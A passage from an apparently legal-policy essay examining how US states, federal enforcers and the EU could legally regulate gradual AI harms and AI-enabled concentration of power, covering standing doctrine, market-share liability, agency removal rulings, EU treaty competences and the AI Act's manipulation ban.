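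Laws that do not mention AI are the most likely to survive any of these bills. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under their ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. A legislature could take the same approach to the three firms in the scenario by giving every rejected job applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision, whether the employer used a language model, a personality test or a spreadsheet. The law would cover some employers who pose no problem, but a federal clause aimed at AI regulation would probably not preempt it.

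### Why states can do little about federal power

A state generally cannot limit the president's use of AI, though Congress can, as far as Article II allows. The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), forbids states to regulate the federal government's operations or to discriminate against it or those it deals with. Maryland could not tax a national bank, and a century later it could not require a mail truck driver to get a state driving licence. So no state could require the US Army to have several officers approve an AI-controlled strike, or stop a federal agency from replacing its staff with models. Such clauses are *barred*, however dangerous the concentration of power they are meant to prevent.

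A state might try to regulate the federal government's suppliers instead. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let the state require out-of-state distillers to label and report liquor they sold to military bases. By analogy, a state could probably require AI developers to file the same reports about models for federal customers as about other models, unless federal secrecy rules prevented it. But the state may not single out federal work. In 2022 the Court unanimously struck down a Washington law that made it easier for workers who had cleaned up a federal nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, because the law imposed costs on the federal government that did not apply to others. That year the Ninth Circuit also ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention, because it would have let the state override a federal decision about how to hold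 detainees. A state ban on supplying AI to the immigration authorities would fail for similar reasons.

The doctrine partly explains why SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude harm from lawful federal activity. California could not have forbidden that activity, but it could perhaps have required developers to include such harm when assessing the risks of their own products.

States can refuse to help run federal programmes, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) held that the federal government cannot conscript state officials for that purpose. A legislature could therefore forbid state police to operate a federal AI surveillance system, or bar them from using armed AI systems without human approval. It could apply the same human approval rule to its National Guard while the governor commands it, but the rule would stop applying if the president called the Guard into federal service. State databases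 are harder to protect. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law on how states may disclose drivers' records, so Congress has some power over what states do with the data they hold. But unless Congress has acted, a state can usually decline to volunteer its records. A president who wanted to run the country with a few loyal officials and many AI models would then have to collect more of the data without the state's help.

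## Who can enforce: standing, causation and agency independence

A valid law against a slow harm may still go unenforced. Private plaintiffs can sue in federal court only if they have been injured themselves, and they will usually need to show which company caused the injury. The government can sue without being injured, but the president can now dismiss the heads of most federal regulators at will. Drafters can avoid many of these problems by choosing carefully who enforces the law.

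### Why a shared harm rarely reaches a federal court

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and judges infer from this that anyone who sues must have standing. The plaintiff must show that she has a concrete injury of her own, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmentalists sued to make the government consider endangered species before it funded projects abroad. Two of them had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened crocodiles and elephants, and they intended to return "some day". The Supreme Court found that this plan was too vague to make their injury imminent. The statute let "any person" sue, but the Court held that Congress cannot turn the public's interest in lawful government into a right that everyone can sue to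 enforce. A voter who sued because AI was weakening democracy would therefore have to show how it had harmed her in particular.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the rule to a company's database. TransUnion, a credit agency, compared only consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his name was on the list. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same alert in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them had standing on the main claim, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The rest lacked standing because an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files had not caused them concrete harm.

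An applicant whom an employer rejected because of a hiring model's misleading score could probably sue in federal court. An applicant whose equally misleading score never left the developer's servers could not claim damages there, even if a federal statute entitled her to $500.

Causation is a further obstacle for people who want the government to regulate someone else. In the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged looser rules for an abortion drug they did not prescribe. They argued that more patients would need emergency care, which would take up their time and raise their insurance costs. All nine justices found this chain of events too speculative or remote to give them standing. The Court also held that the doctors' associations could not gain standing by spending money to oppose the rules.

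The causal links would be just as weak if a citizen sued a federal agency for ignoring the three firms in the slow scenario. She would have to show that regulation would have changed what the developers sold, that employers would then have behaved differently, and that one of them would have hired her. A rival developer would have a better chance, because courts often accept that lax regulation of a business can injure its competitors. If nobody has standing, the Court is willing to leave the matter to politics.

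Companies rarely have this difficulty, because they almost always have standing to challenge a law that requires or forbids them to do something. So federal lawsuits tend to weaken such laws more than they strengthen them.

None of this limits what Congress may prohibit. In *TransUnion*, the Court gives the example of a factory in Maine that illegally pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour can sue and a stranger in Hawaii cannot, but the factory has still broken the law and the government can punish it. A clause that let any American claim damages in federal court for excessive concentration of AI would be *barred*, but the same limit on concentration could be *open* if the Justice Department enforced it.

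### Plaintiffs who can still sue

A widely shared injury can be enough for standing. Breyer's majority opinion in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) let a group of voters challenge the commission's decision that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee was not a "political committee" and so did not have to disclose its members, contributions and spending. The voters' injury was the lack of this information. According to the commission's summary of the ruling, the connection with voting made the injury concrete enough, even though many other people shared it.

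Congress could use *Akins* by giving voters a right to specific facts, such as which AI companies fund a candidate or how many benefit claims an agency decides using an AI model. Voters who sued under that right and won would get only the information. The right would be less secure if it had nothing to do with voting. In *TransUnion* the Court rejected a claim based on badly formatted letters, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that they failed to receive any information or were harmed by not having it. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business advocacy group, reads the case as holding that failure to disclose alone is not a concrete harm.

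States can sometimes sue where individuals cannot. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court ruled five to four that Massachusetts could challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, because rising seas were taking the state's coastal land. The agency argued that American cars contributed little to a global problem. The majority answered that American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and that a plaintiff need not show that a ruling would solve the whole problem.

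A state might similarly claim standing because automation is reducing its income tax revenue. In 1992 the Supreme Court let Wyoming sue over lost taxes on coal. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023) it refused to let two states challenge federal immigration enforcement priorities that raised their costs, and warned that indirect effects on state budgets are a weak basis for standing. A state that could only forecast a loss of revenue would probably lack standing.

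State courts can allow more of these suits because Article III does not bind them. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that a candidate could sue over a political advertisement that lacked a required disclosure, without showing harm. Illinois lets people sue a company that collects their fingerprints without proper consent, even if they suffer no further harm. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, suggested that state courts might become the only place for cases like Ramirez's. The Institute for Legal Reform devotes a chapter to defending companies in state courts.

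Some states allow fewer private suits. California's main unfair competition law, for example, has required private plaintiffs to show lost money or property since 2004. Broad rights to sue can also lead to excessive damages. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion because Illinois counted every fingerprint scan as a separate violation, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. A state that lets job applicants sue over missing human review should count one violation per applicant, not one for each time a model processes the applicant's file.

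A government that sues under its own statute doesn't need an injured plaintiff, because the violation itself is enough. SB 53 relies on this by letting only the attorney general seek civil penalties. The disadvantage is that nobody else can sue for them if the attorney general chooses not to.

### When every contribution is small

At trial, a plaintiff with standing must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant. Each of the three firms can truthfully answer that employers would have bought a similar model from one of the other two. A court that applies this test to one firm at a time would find that none of them caused the harm, even though the three produced it together.

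Pollution law avoids the problem by regulating each contribution. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory needs a permit to discharge pollutants from a pipe into a river. A prosecutor has to prove the discharge, but not that it killed any fish. If the river stays too dirty, regulators estimate how much pollution it can absorb and divide that amount among the sources. In 1990 Congress took a similar approach to acid rain, capping power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions nationally and requiring a tradable allowance for each ton.

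A hiring law could likewise treat each rejection without the required human review as a violation, whatever its effect on society. Setting an overall cap on automated decisions is harder because nobody knows how many an economy can absorb before people lose influence over it, whereas scientists can measure the oxygen in a river. A legislature could still choose a number for an ordinary economic rule, as it does for speed limits, but it should admit that the number is a judgement.

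Courts sometimes divide liability after the harm has occurred. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not tell which one had supplied her mother. California's Supreme Court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

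In a hypothetical AI case, five developers hold 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the market for lending models, and a court finds that the models together cost borrowers $1 billion in excess interest. The amounts depend on which developers are in court. The last two columns of the table assume that the two smallest developers are bankrupt.

| Market share | All five pay | The other three pay only their own shares | The other three also cover the gap |
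|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $400 million | $400 million | $471 million |
| 25% | $250 million | $250 million | $294 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $200 million | $235 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| Borrowers receive | $1 billion | $850 million | $1 billion |

In 1988 California's Supreme Court chose the rule in the third column, under which victims bear the $150 million shortfall. A legislature could enact a different rule.

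Market-share liability also gives developers a weak incentive to improve their models. Suppose harm is initially proportional to market share, and the largest developer halves the harm from its model. The total loss falls by $200 million, to $800 million, and the developer pays 40% of that, or $320 million instead of $400 million. It therefore saves $80 million by preventing $200 million of harm. If the smallest developer does the same, it prevents $25 million of harm and saves $1.25 million. The rule also undercharges a small developer with an unusually harmful model. Charging each developer for the harmful loans its model caused would avoid both problems, but a court that could trace those loans would have little need for market-share liability.

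The market-share liability adopted in *Sindell* fits AI less well than it fit DES. DES pills were interchangeable, so over many cases a company's market share roughly matched its share of the injuries. Lending models differ from one another, so a developer's market share may not match the harm its model caused. Courts in several states, including Illinois and Iowa, rejected market-share liability even for DES. Legislatures are freer to adopt it, and New York passed a similar law in 2024 to charge large fossil fuel companies $75 billion in proportion to their past emissions. The federal government sued to block the law.

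All of this assumes that someone can calculate the $1 billion. Unlike excess interest, political influence has no price, since it is illegal to sell a vote. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, researchers working for Alaska asked households what they would pay to prevent another one, and arrived at $2.8 billion. A similar survey about influence would give more weight to the rich, who can afford to pay more for it. Influence is also relative, so one group's loss may be another's gain, and the total might be zero.

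In *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986), the Supreme Court held that juries may not award damages for the abstract value of a constitutional right, though it acknowledged older cases that let people recover money when officials had kept them from voting. A citizen whose vote merely counts for less because officials rely on AI companies' advice has a much weaker claim. For political harms, a fixed fine for specified conduct works better than compensation because nobody has to value the loss.

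### A regulator the president can dismiss

Someone has to enforce the fines, and choosing who is awkward if the law is meant to stop a president from using AI to concentrate power. For most of a century, Congress would have given the job to an independent commission, but the Supreme Court has now largely ruled that out.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court let President Wilson fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court sided with Humphrey's estate because it considered the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress gave dozens of other agencies similar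 protection.

The Court then narrowed the exception. In 1988 it upheld limits on removing an independent prosecutor, but remarked that the FTC's powers would by then count as executive, at least to some degree. It rejected two layers of removal protection at an accounting regulator in 2010, and removal protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove those who exercise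 it for him. Executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers, so a clause protecting its leaders from dismissal is *barred* at the federal level.

The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency could not rely on a history that goes back to the national banks of the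 early republic. Existing agencies may also lack protection. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts did not include the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination in hiring, among his examples of possible exceptions.

Roberts argued that presidential control of agencies protects the public because voters know whom to blame and can vote the president out. The argument is serious when applied to ordinary regulation, since an unaccountable commission is itself a small concentration of power. It is much weaker when the danger is a coup, because voters could then lose the ability to remove the president.

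*Slaughter* also makes broad delegations riskier. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but observed that presidents can now effectively use the legislative and judicial powers that Congress gave to independent agencies. He doubted that Congress would have given them so much power if it had known this would happen. This risk strengthens the case for precise duties and fixed thresholds, which make selective enforcement harder.

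Congress could also require a quorum of commissioners or a supermajority vote before the agency acts. The Congressional Research Service notes that a supermajority rule on a politically balanced commission would require the consent of at least one minority-party member. Such rules can stop a president from misusing an agency, but they cannot make the agency act. A president who wanted no enforcement could fire the minority members and leave their seats empty, letting the commission fall below its quorum.

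When the Court has struck down a clause limiting the President's power to remove an agency's leaders, it has usually left the rest of the statute in force. A powerful regulator meant to check the President might then end up under the President's control. If Congress would rather have no regulator than one the President controls, it should specify in the statute that the agency's most dangerous powers lapse if a court invalidates its independence.

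### Other enforcers

The Supreme Court left room for bodies that investigate and inform Congress without executing the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is the obvious model. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. A similar office could inspect the government's AI systems for hidden loyalties and publish what it found. This option is *open* as long as the office does not issue orders or fines. Its weakness is that the office may be refused access to what it needs to inspect. When the GAO sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. Congress would do better to withhold money from any system the office's inspectors have not been allowed to examine than to rely on lawsuits for access.

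Inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside federal agencies, have better access but less protection from removal. President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors can catch a department that buys untested software, but if the president is responsible for the problem, he can replace them.

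Federal judges have life tenure, which makes them the most independent of the possible enforcers, but they have to wait for a case. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to bring one against a president who ignores a statute, under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). A drafter can involve judges earlier by requiring a warrant before an agency uses AI to monitor people inside the country. Judges already approve wiretaps this way, without waiting for the target to find out and sue. A warrant requirement would not work for a decision to replace 10,000 officials with models, because a warrant needs a particular target.

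Licensed private auditors could test models before companies sell them. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but SB 53 does not. The president cannot fire private auditors, though he could control a federal agency that licenses them. A more ordinary danger is that auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories polluted less. An AI law could copy this arrangement for well-defined tasks, such as testing a model for secret instructions or counting unreviewed rejections.

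State attorneys general are probably the best enforcers against companies. Voters elect them in 43 states, the president cannot remove them, and they can sue in state courts without meeting Article III's requirements. *Slaughter* rests on Article II, so it does not stop a state from creating its own independent AI commission. Congress can authorise state attorneys general to enforce federal law, as it has for children's online privacy. After *Slaughter*, a company may object that this gives executive power to officials whom the president does not control. The Supreme Court made a similar point about local police in *Printz*. A state avoids that objection if it enacts the duty in its own law. Its attorney general could then sue a developer that put hidden instructions into a model sold to the state.

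## What the EU has power to legislate

The European Union has only the powers that its 27 member states have given it by treaty, whereas a US state can legislate on any subject unless the Constitution or a federal law stops it. An EU drafter therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that supports the law, before considering free speech or vague wording. No article mentions concentrated power or people's influence over their institutions. But the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has let the EU pursue many other aims through its power over trade between member states, and a law against some slow AI harms could rely on the same power.

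### Conferral, subsidiarity and proportionality

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) limits EU legislation through the principles of conferral, subsidiarity and proportionality. Under conferral, the Union may act only where the treaties give it power, and all other powers stay with the member states. Under subsidiarity, where both could act, the Union should act only if the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union could do better because of the scale of the action. Under proportionality, a law must not go further than its aim requires.

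In practice, conferral is the rule most likely to get a law annulled. The Court has never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity, and it is unlikely to start with one on frontier AI, because a handful of companies sell the same models in all 27 member states. A law on how town councils may use chatbots would be easier to challenge on subsidiarity grounds.

### The internal market power

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws to help establish or run the internal market, where goods, services, people and capital can cross borders freely. Both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must agree. The Council needs only a qualified majority, usually 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65% of the population, so no single government can block a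 law.

The leading case on the limits of this power is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), known as *Tobacco Advertising I*. In 1998 the EU adopted a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaties did not let it harmonise national laws simply to protect health, so it relied on its power to harmonise them for the internal market. Germany sued, and the Court annulled the directive. It held that the EU has no general power to regulate the internal market, and that a law must genuinely improve the conditions for trade or competition. Neither differences between national rules nor an abstract risk of obstacles to trade is enough to justify such a law.

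The Court reasoned that strict rules in one country could keep out a magazine printed in another, so the EU could have harmonised tobacco advertising in magazines. But banning tobacco advertisements on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays did not help anyone trade in these things. The directive also failed to guarantee that products which complied with it could circulate freely. The Court accepted, however, that health could be a decisive factor in a law that met the market conditions. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, and Germany challenged it unsuccessfully.

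In *Vodafone* (2010), the Court upheld caps on what mobile operators charged customers for calls abroad. The operators objected that a retail price cap protects consumers and removes no barrier to trade. The Court replied that national governments were under pressure to bring prices down and would probably have done so in different ways. The EU could act before that happened, and could cap retail as well as wholesale prices because operators might not have passed wholesale savings on to customers.

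In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court went further and upheld a ban on menthol cigarettes and a requirement that health warnings cover 65% of the front and back of each packet. International guidelines had urged governments to restrict flavours but left them free to choose how, so national rules would probably have diverged.

A law can pass these tests even if its main purpose is clearly something other than regulating the market. After the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted a directive requiring phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for the police. Ireland argued that this was a law about crime. In 2009 the Court upheld the directive's market basis because different national storage rules imposed different costs on companies. Five years later, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it declared the directive invalid for violating privacy.

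### Turning a slow harm into a trade problem

A regulation that only protected "human influence over institutions" would fail under *Tobacco Advertising I*. Its drafter would have to find national rules that obstruct trade or distort competition, or show that such rules are likely, and then write a law that removes or prevents those effects.

Some national rules already differ. Under Italy's AI law of September 2025, lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support work that remains mainly human. Suppose France required employers to have a person review every rejected job application, while Poland required them only to tell applicants about the software. A company selling hiring software would need a different version for each country. The EU could replace these rules with a single duty of human review and guarantee that compliant software could be sold throughout the EU. That clause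 would be *open* as far as EU competence is concerned.

The EU's power to act against a slow harm therefore grows as member states legislate against it in different ways. A drafter can collect national laws and bills as evidence of these differences. Once the EU legislates, states often lose the freedom to be stricter. Article 114 lets them keep or introduce stricter rules only on limited grounds and with the Commission's approval, although the AI Act allows national laws that protect workers better.

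Some dangers have little to do with trade. A chief executive might use an unreleased model to gain control over a government without selling the model. The EU could argue that different national rules on internal models would influence where companies do their research and so distort competition. A similar argument worked for stored phone records, but in that case member states already had different rules. A law on who may use unreleased models is therefore *burdened*, at least until some member states pass their own.

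### Did Article 114 force the AI Act into its present form?

Some scholars trace the AI Act's neglect of social harms to its legal basis. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) found that much of the draft's wording came from a 2008 decision on product safety. The draft's main enforcers, market surveillance authorities, are also common in EU product law. The Act treats a high-risk AI system rather like a lift, whose manufacturer checks it against a list of requirements, documents the result and attaches a CE mark to show compliance with EU rules. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that this model fits badly with fundamental rights, because product-safety methods were designed for dangers that engineers can test and measure.

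On this account, the EU had little choice. The Court said in 1996 that the treaties gave what was then the European Community no general power to legislate on human rights, so the Commission wrote a law that requires products to be checked one at a time and built protections for rights into it.

The legal basis explains why the Act has to address markets, but nothing in Article 114 requires CE marks or inspections of individual products. The Act itself departs from the product model. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the combination of health, safety and fundamental rights as innovative. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) points to Article 27, which requires many users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. The Act's duties on systemic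 risk also cover a model's possible effects on society long after its release. The EU chose the product-safety form, and several other laws with the same legal basis take very different forms.

### What the EU has already done with the same power

**The Digital Markets Act** of 2022 comes closest to a law against private concentration. It regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU revenue of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and also runs a listed service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals', for example, and the Commission does not first have to prove that they abused their position. If a gatekeeper breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can order it to sell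 part of its business or temporarily ban it from buying other companies.

The EU could rely on Article 114 for the Digital Markets Act because Germany had already passed its own law on large digital platforms. The Act as adopted lists cloud computing and virtual assistants but not general-purpose AI models, though legislators can add them. Because the Act aims for fair and open markets, it would, like antitrust law, do little about the three firms in the slow scenario. Courts also review how the Commission applies it. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reported a setback for the Commission in June.

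**The Digital Services Act**, also from 2022, comes closer to addressing gradual disempowerment. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over how it had handled such risks around Romania's presidential election. The duty resembles the California risk-assessment requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked. It applies to chatbots only if they count as platforms or search engines.

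Amazon challenged these duties after the Commission put its online shop on the list of very large platforms. It argued that shops, unlike banks, do not form a system and so cannot create systemic risks. The General Court of the European Union answered in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) that the Act concerns risks to "society as a whole" that could affect a large part of the population, whether or not the platforms depend on one another. DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk "systemic"?* calls this the first substantial, though partial, clarification of the term.

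The ruling suggests that EU courts will accept a diffuse harm as a reason to regulate. Those three firms would also reach a large part of the population without forming a system in Amazon's sense. But Amazon relied on its fundamental rights and did not dispute the legal basis, so the General Court did not decide how far Article 114 extends. The judgment is also not final, because Amazon has appealed (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The Commission won but has appealed too, because it thinks the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

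**The political advertising regulation** has applied in full since October 2025 and rests on Articles 114 and 16. Political advertisements must carry a label and state who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. A US court would probably treat these limits on targeting much as the Supreme Court treated Vermont's limits on drug marketing in *Sorrell*. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. The regulation covers paid messages and organised campaigns, but not the unpaid political answers a chatbot gives its users.

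### Hungary's challenge to the Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 is the hardest test of Article 114 among these laws. It protects the independence of public broadcasters and limits the use of spyware against journalists. It also requires member states to assess whether media mergers threaten pluralism and editorial independence, so it regulates concentration partly to protect democracy.

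Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the Act. According to the summary in *Case C-486/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), Hungary argues that the Act's real purpose is to promote democracy and the rule of law, for which Article 114 provides no legal basis. It also argues that nobody has identified the trade obstacles the Act removes, that culture and national security are the member states' responsibility, and that the Act leaves key concepts undefined. A government opposed to an EU law on AI and power could reuse almost all of these arguments.

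Under *Philip Morris*, a law may have another purpose if it also helps the market, so the first argument is weak. Hungary's point about obstacles is stronger. Media companies do invest across borders, and a national regulator can keep them out by blocking mergers for political reasons, but the effect of a public broadcaster's director being independent on trade is harder to see. If the Court accepted that link, drafters could rely on equally indirect links in an AI law. If it struck down only the rules on public broadcasters, rules on private concentration would look safer than rules on how a state runs its own institutions.

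In January, while the case was pending, the civil liberties group Liberties (2026) submitted a paper defending the Act. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) listed the case in May without a result. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) reports that Viktor Orbán's government, which brought the case, lost the April election. Its successor may prefer to drop the case, which would leave drafters without a ruling to guide them.

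Another Hungarian case has strengthened the EU's position against governments. On 21 April 2026 the Court ruled for the first time that a member state had breached Article 2 TEU, which lists the Union's founding values, including democracy and the rule of law. The breach arose from a law restricting portrayals of gay and transgender people. Grogan and Grabowska-Moroz (2026), in *The (Still) Missing Chapter*, note that the Court has linked internal market rules to these values. The Commission could try the same argument against a government that used AI to dismantle democratic checks. However, Wahl quotes the Court as limiting the argument to "manifest and particularly serious breaches", and gradual changes rarely become manifest until a late stage. The ruling also creates no new power to legislate. SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026) stresses that the Union must defend its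 values within the limits of its powers.

### Where another treaty article applies

Article 114(2) excludes taxes, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employed people. The EU can still legislate on parts of these subjects under other articles, but often only if every government agrees.

| Proposal | Treaty article | Vote in the Council | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on AI developers to assess risks to elections | 114 TFEU | Qualified majority | Must help the internal market |
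| Limits on using personal data for political persuasion | 16 TFEU | Qualified majority | Covers only personal data |
| Human control over automated management of workers | 153 TFEU | Qualified majority for working conditions | Unanimity for rules on dismissal as such |
| Guaranteed share of national income for wages | None | – | Article 153(5) excludes pay |
| Tax on automation | 113 or 115 TFEU | Unanimity | Any government can block it |
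| General law against disempowerment | 352 TFEU | Unanimity, with Parliament's consent | Cannot avoid exclusions elsewhere in the treaties |
| Rules for armies' and intelligence services' own AI | None | – | National security belongs to the states |

**Personal data.** Article 16 lets the EU protect personal data without having to identify a trade barrier. In the AI Act, it supports only a few restrictions on police uses of AI such as remote facial recognition. It is also the basis of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's automated score is such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The rule protects individual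 borrowers but does not limit concentration.

**Work.** The Platform Work Directive rests on Articles 153 and 16, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, and requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close their accounts. A drafter could extend this approach to other workers.

Article 153(5) excludes pay from the powers that Article 153 gives the EU, so Denmark asked the Court to annul a directive on adequate minimum wages. Hurst, in *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp*, explains that the Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, wanted to annul all of it, but the judges removed only limited parts. The test, according to the official summary in EUR-Lex's *Case C-19/23*, is whether a measure amounts to "direct interference" in the determination of pay. In its November 2025 ruling, the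 Court struck out a list of factors that governments had to consider when setting minimum wages, and a rule that automatic indexation must not lower those wages. It kept the duty to promote collective bargaining. So the EU could not guarantee workers a fixed share of GDP as AI replaced them, but it could probably require employers to consult workers before replacing them.

**Taxes and the flexibility clause.** In 2018 the Commission proposed a tax on large digital companies, but a few governments blocked it. An EU tax on automation would also need every government's agreement, although each country could adopt its own. Article 352, the flexibility clause, lets the EU pursue a treaty objective when no other article gives it the power to do so. A general law against disempowerment might qualify, since the EU's objectives include promoting its values. But every government would have to agree,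 including any that was using AI to concentrate power, and the German government could not vote for the law until its parliament had approved.

**National security.** Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security is each member state's sole responsibility, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU is therefore *barred* from banning armies loyal only to a prime minister, much as a US state would be barred from banning the president's use of AI. The exception is narrower for private companies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice applied EU privacy law to telecoms companies that had to keep data for the security services. According to Cole, Advocate General Ćapeta advised in March 2026 that EU telecoms law applies when Estonia, on security grounds, requires operators to get permission for Huawei equipment. The EU could therefore regulate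 companies that sell AI to both banks and armies, at least for their civilian products.

**Competition.** Article 102 TFEU lets the EU fine a company for abusing a dominant position but not merely for having one, so it leaves much the same gap as the Sherman Act. The EU can also block mergers, though it may not always have jurisdiction. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology. The Commission regarded this as a merger, but the deal was too small to fall under its ordinary powers. Seven member states asked it to investigate anyway. They withdrew their requests after the Court ruled in *Illumina* that states cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

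### The ban on manipulation

The EU has enacted one rule that would almost certainly fail in the United States. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

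Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to win votes for one party by inventing statistics. The technique is deceptive and may change some votes, but it is much less clear whether a changed vote is "significant harm". The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on health and financial interests in particular, which leaves room for other harms but does not suggest this one. If the chatbot used true but one-sided arguments, a regulator would probably not reach the question of harm, because the technique would be ordinary persuasion.

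The 2021 draft was even narrower, covering only physical or psychological harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. The final text partly answers this objection because it covers harm to groups and its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. A gambling app that causes people small losses for years could be covered if someone can show what the AI contributed.

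The EU could have legislated under Article 114 without the harm threshold. Its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses the same power to ban practices that mislead consumers into purchases, without requiring proof that the purchase hurt them. A legislature could take a similar approach to chatbots that hide who is paying for a recommendation. It could also cover political recommendations, although the rights to expression and information would then matter more.

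### Legal certainty

EU law has no separate vagueness doctrine, but the principle of legal certainty serves a similar purpose. Rules must be clear and predictable, especially when they impose penalties, and Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids criminal punishment without a law that defines the offence. The Court does not require perfect precision, and it has upheld heavy fines under broadly worded competition rules, partly because companies can take legal advice and read earlier cases.

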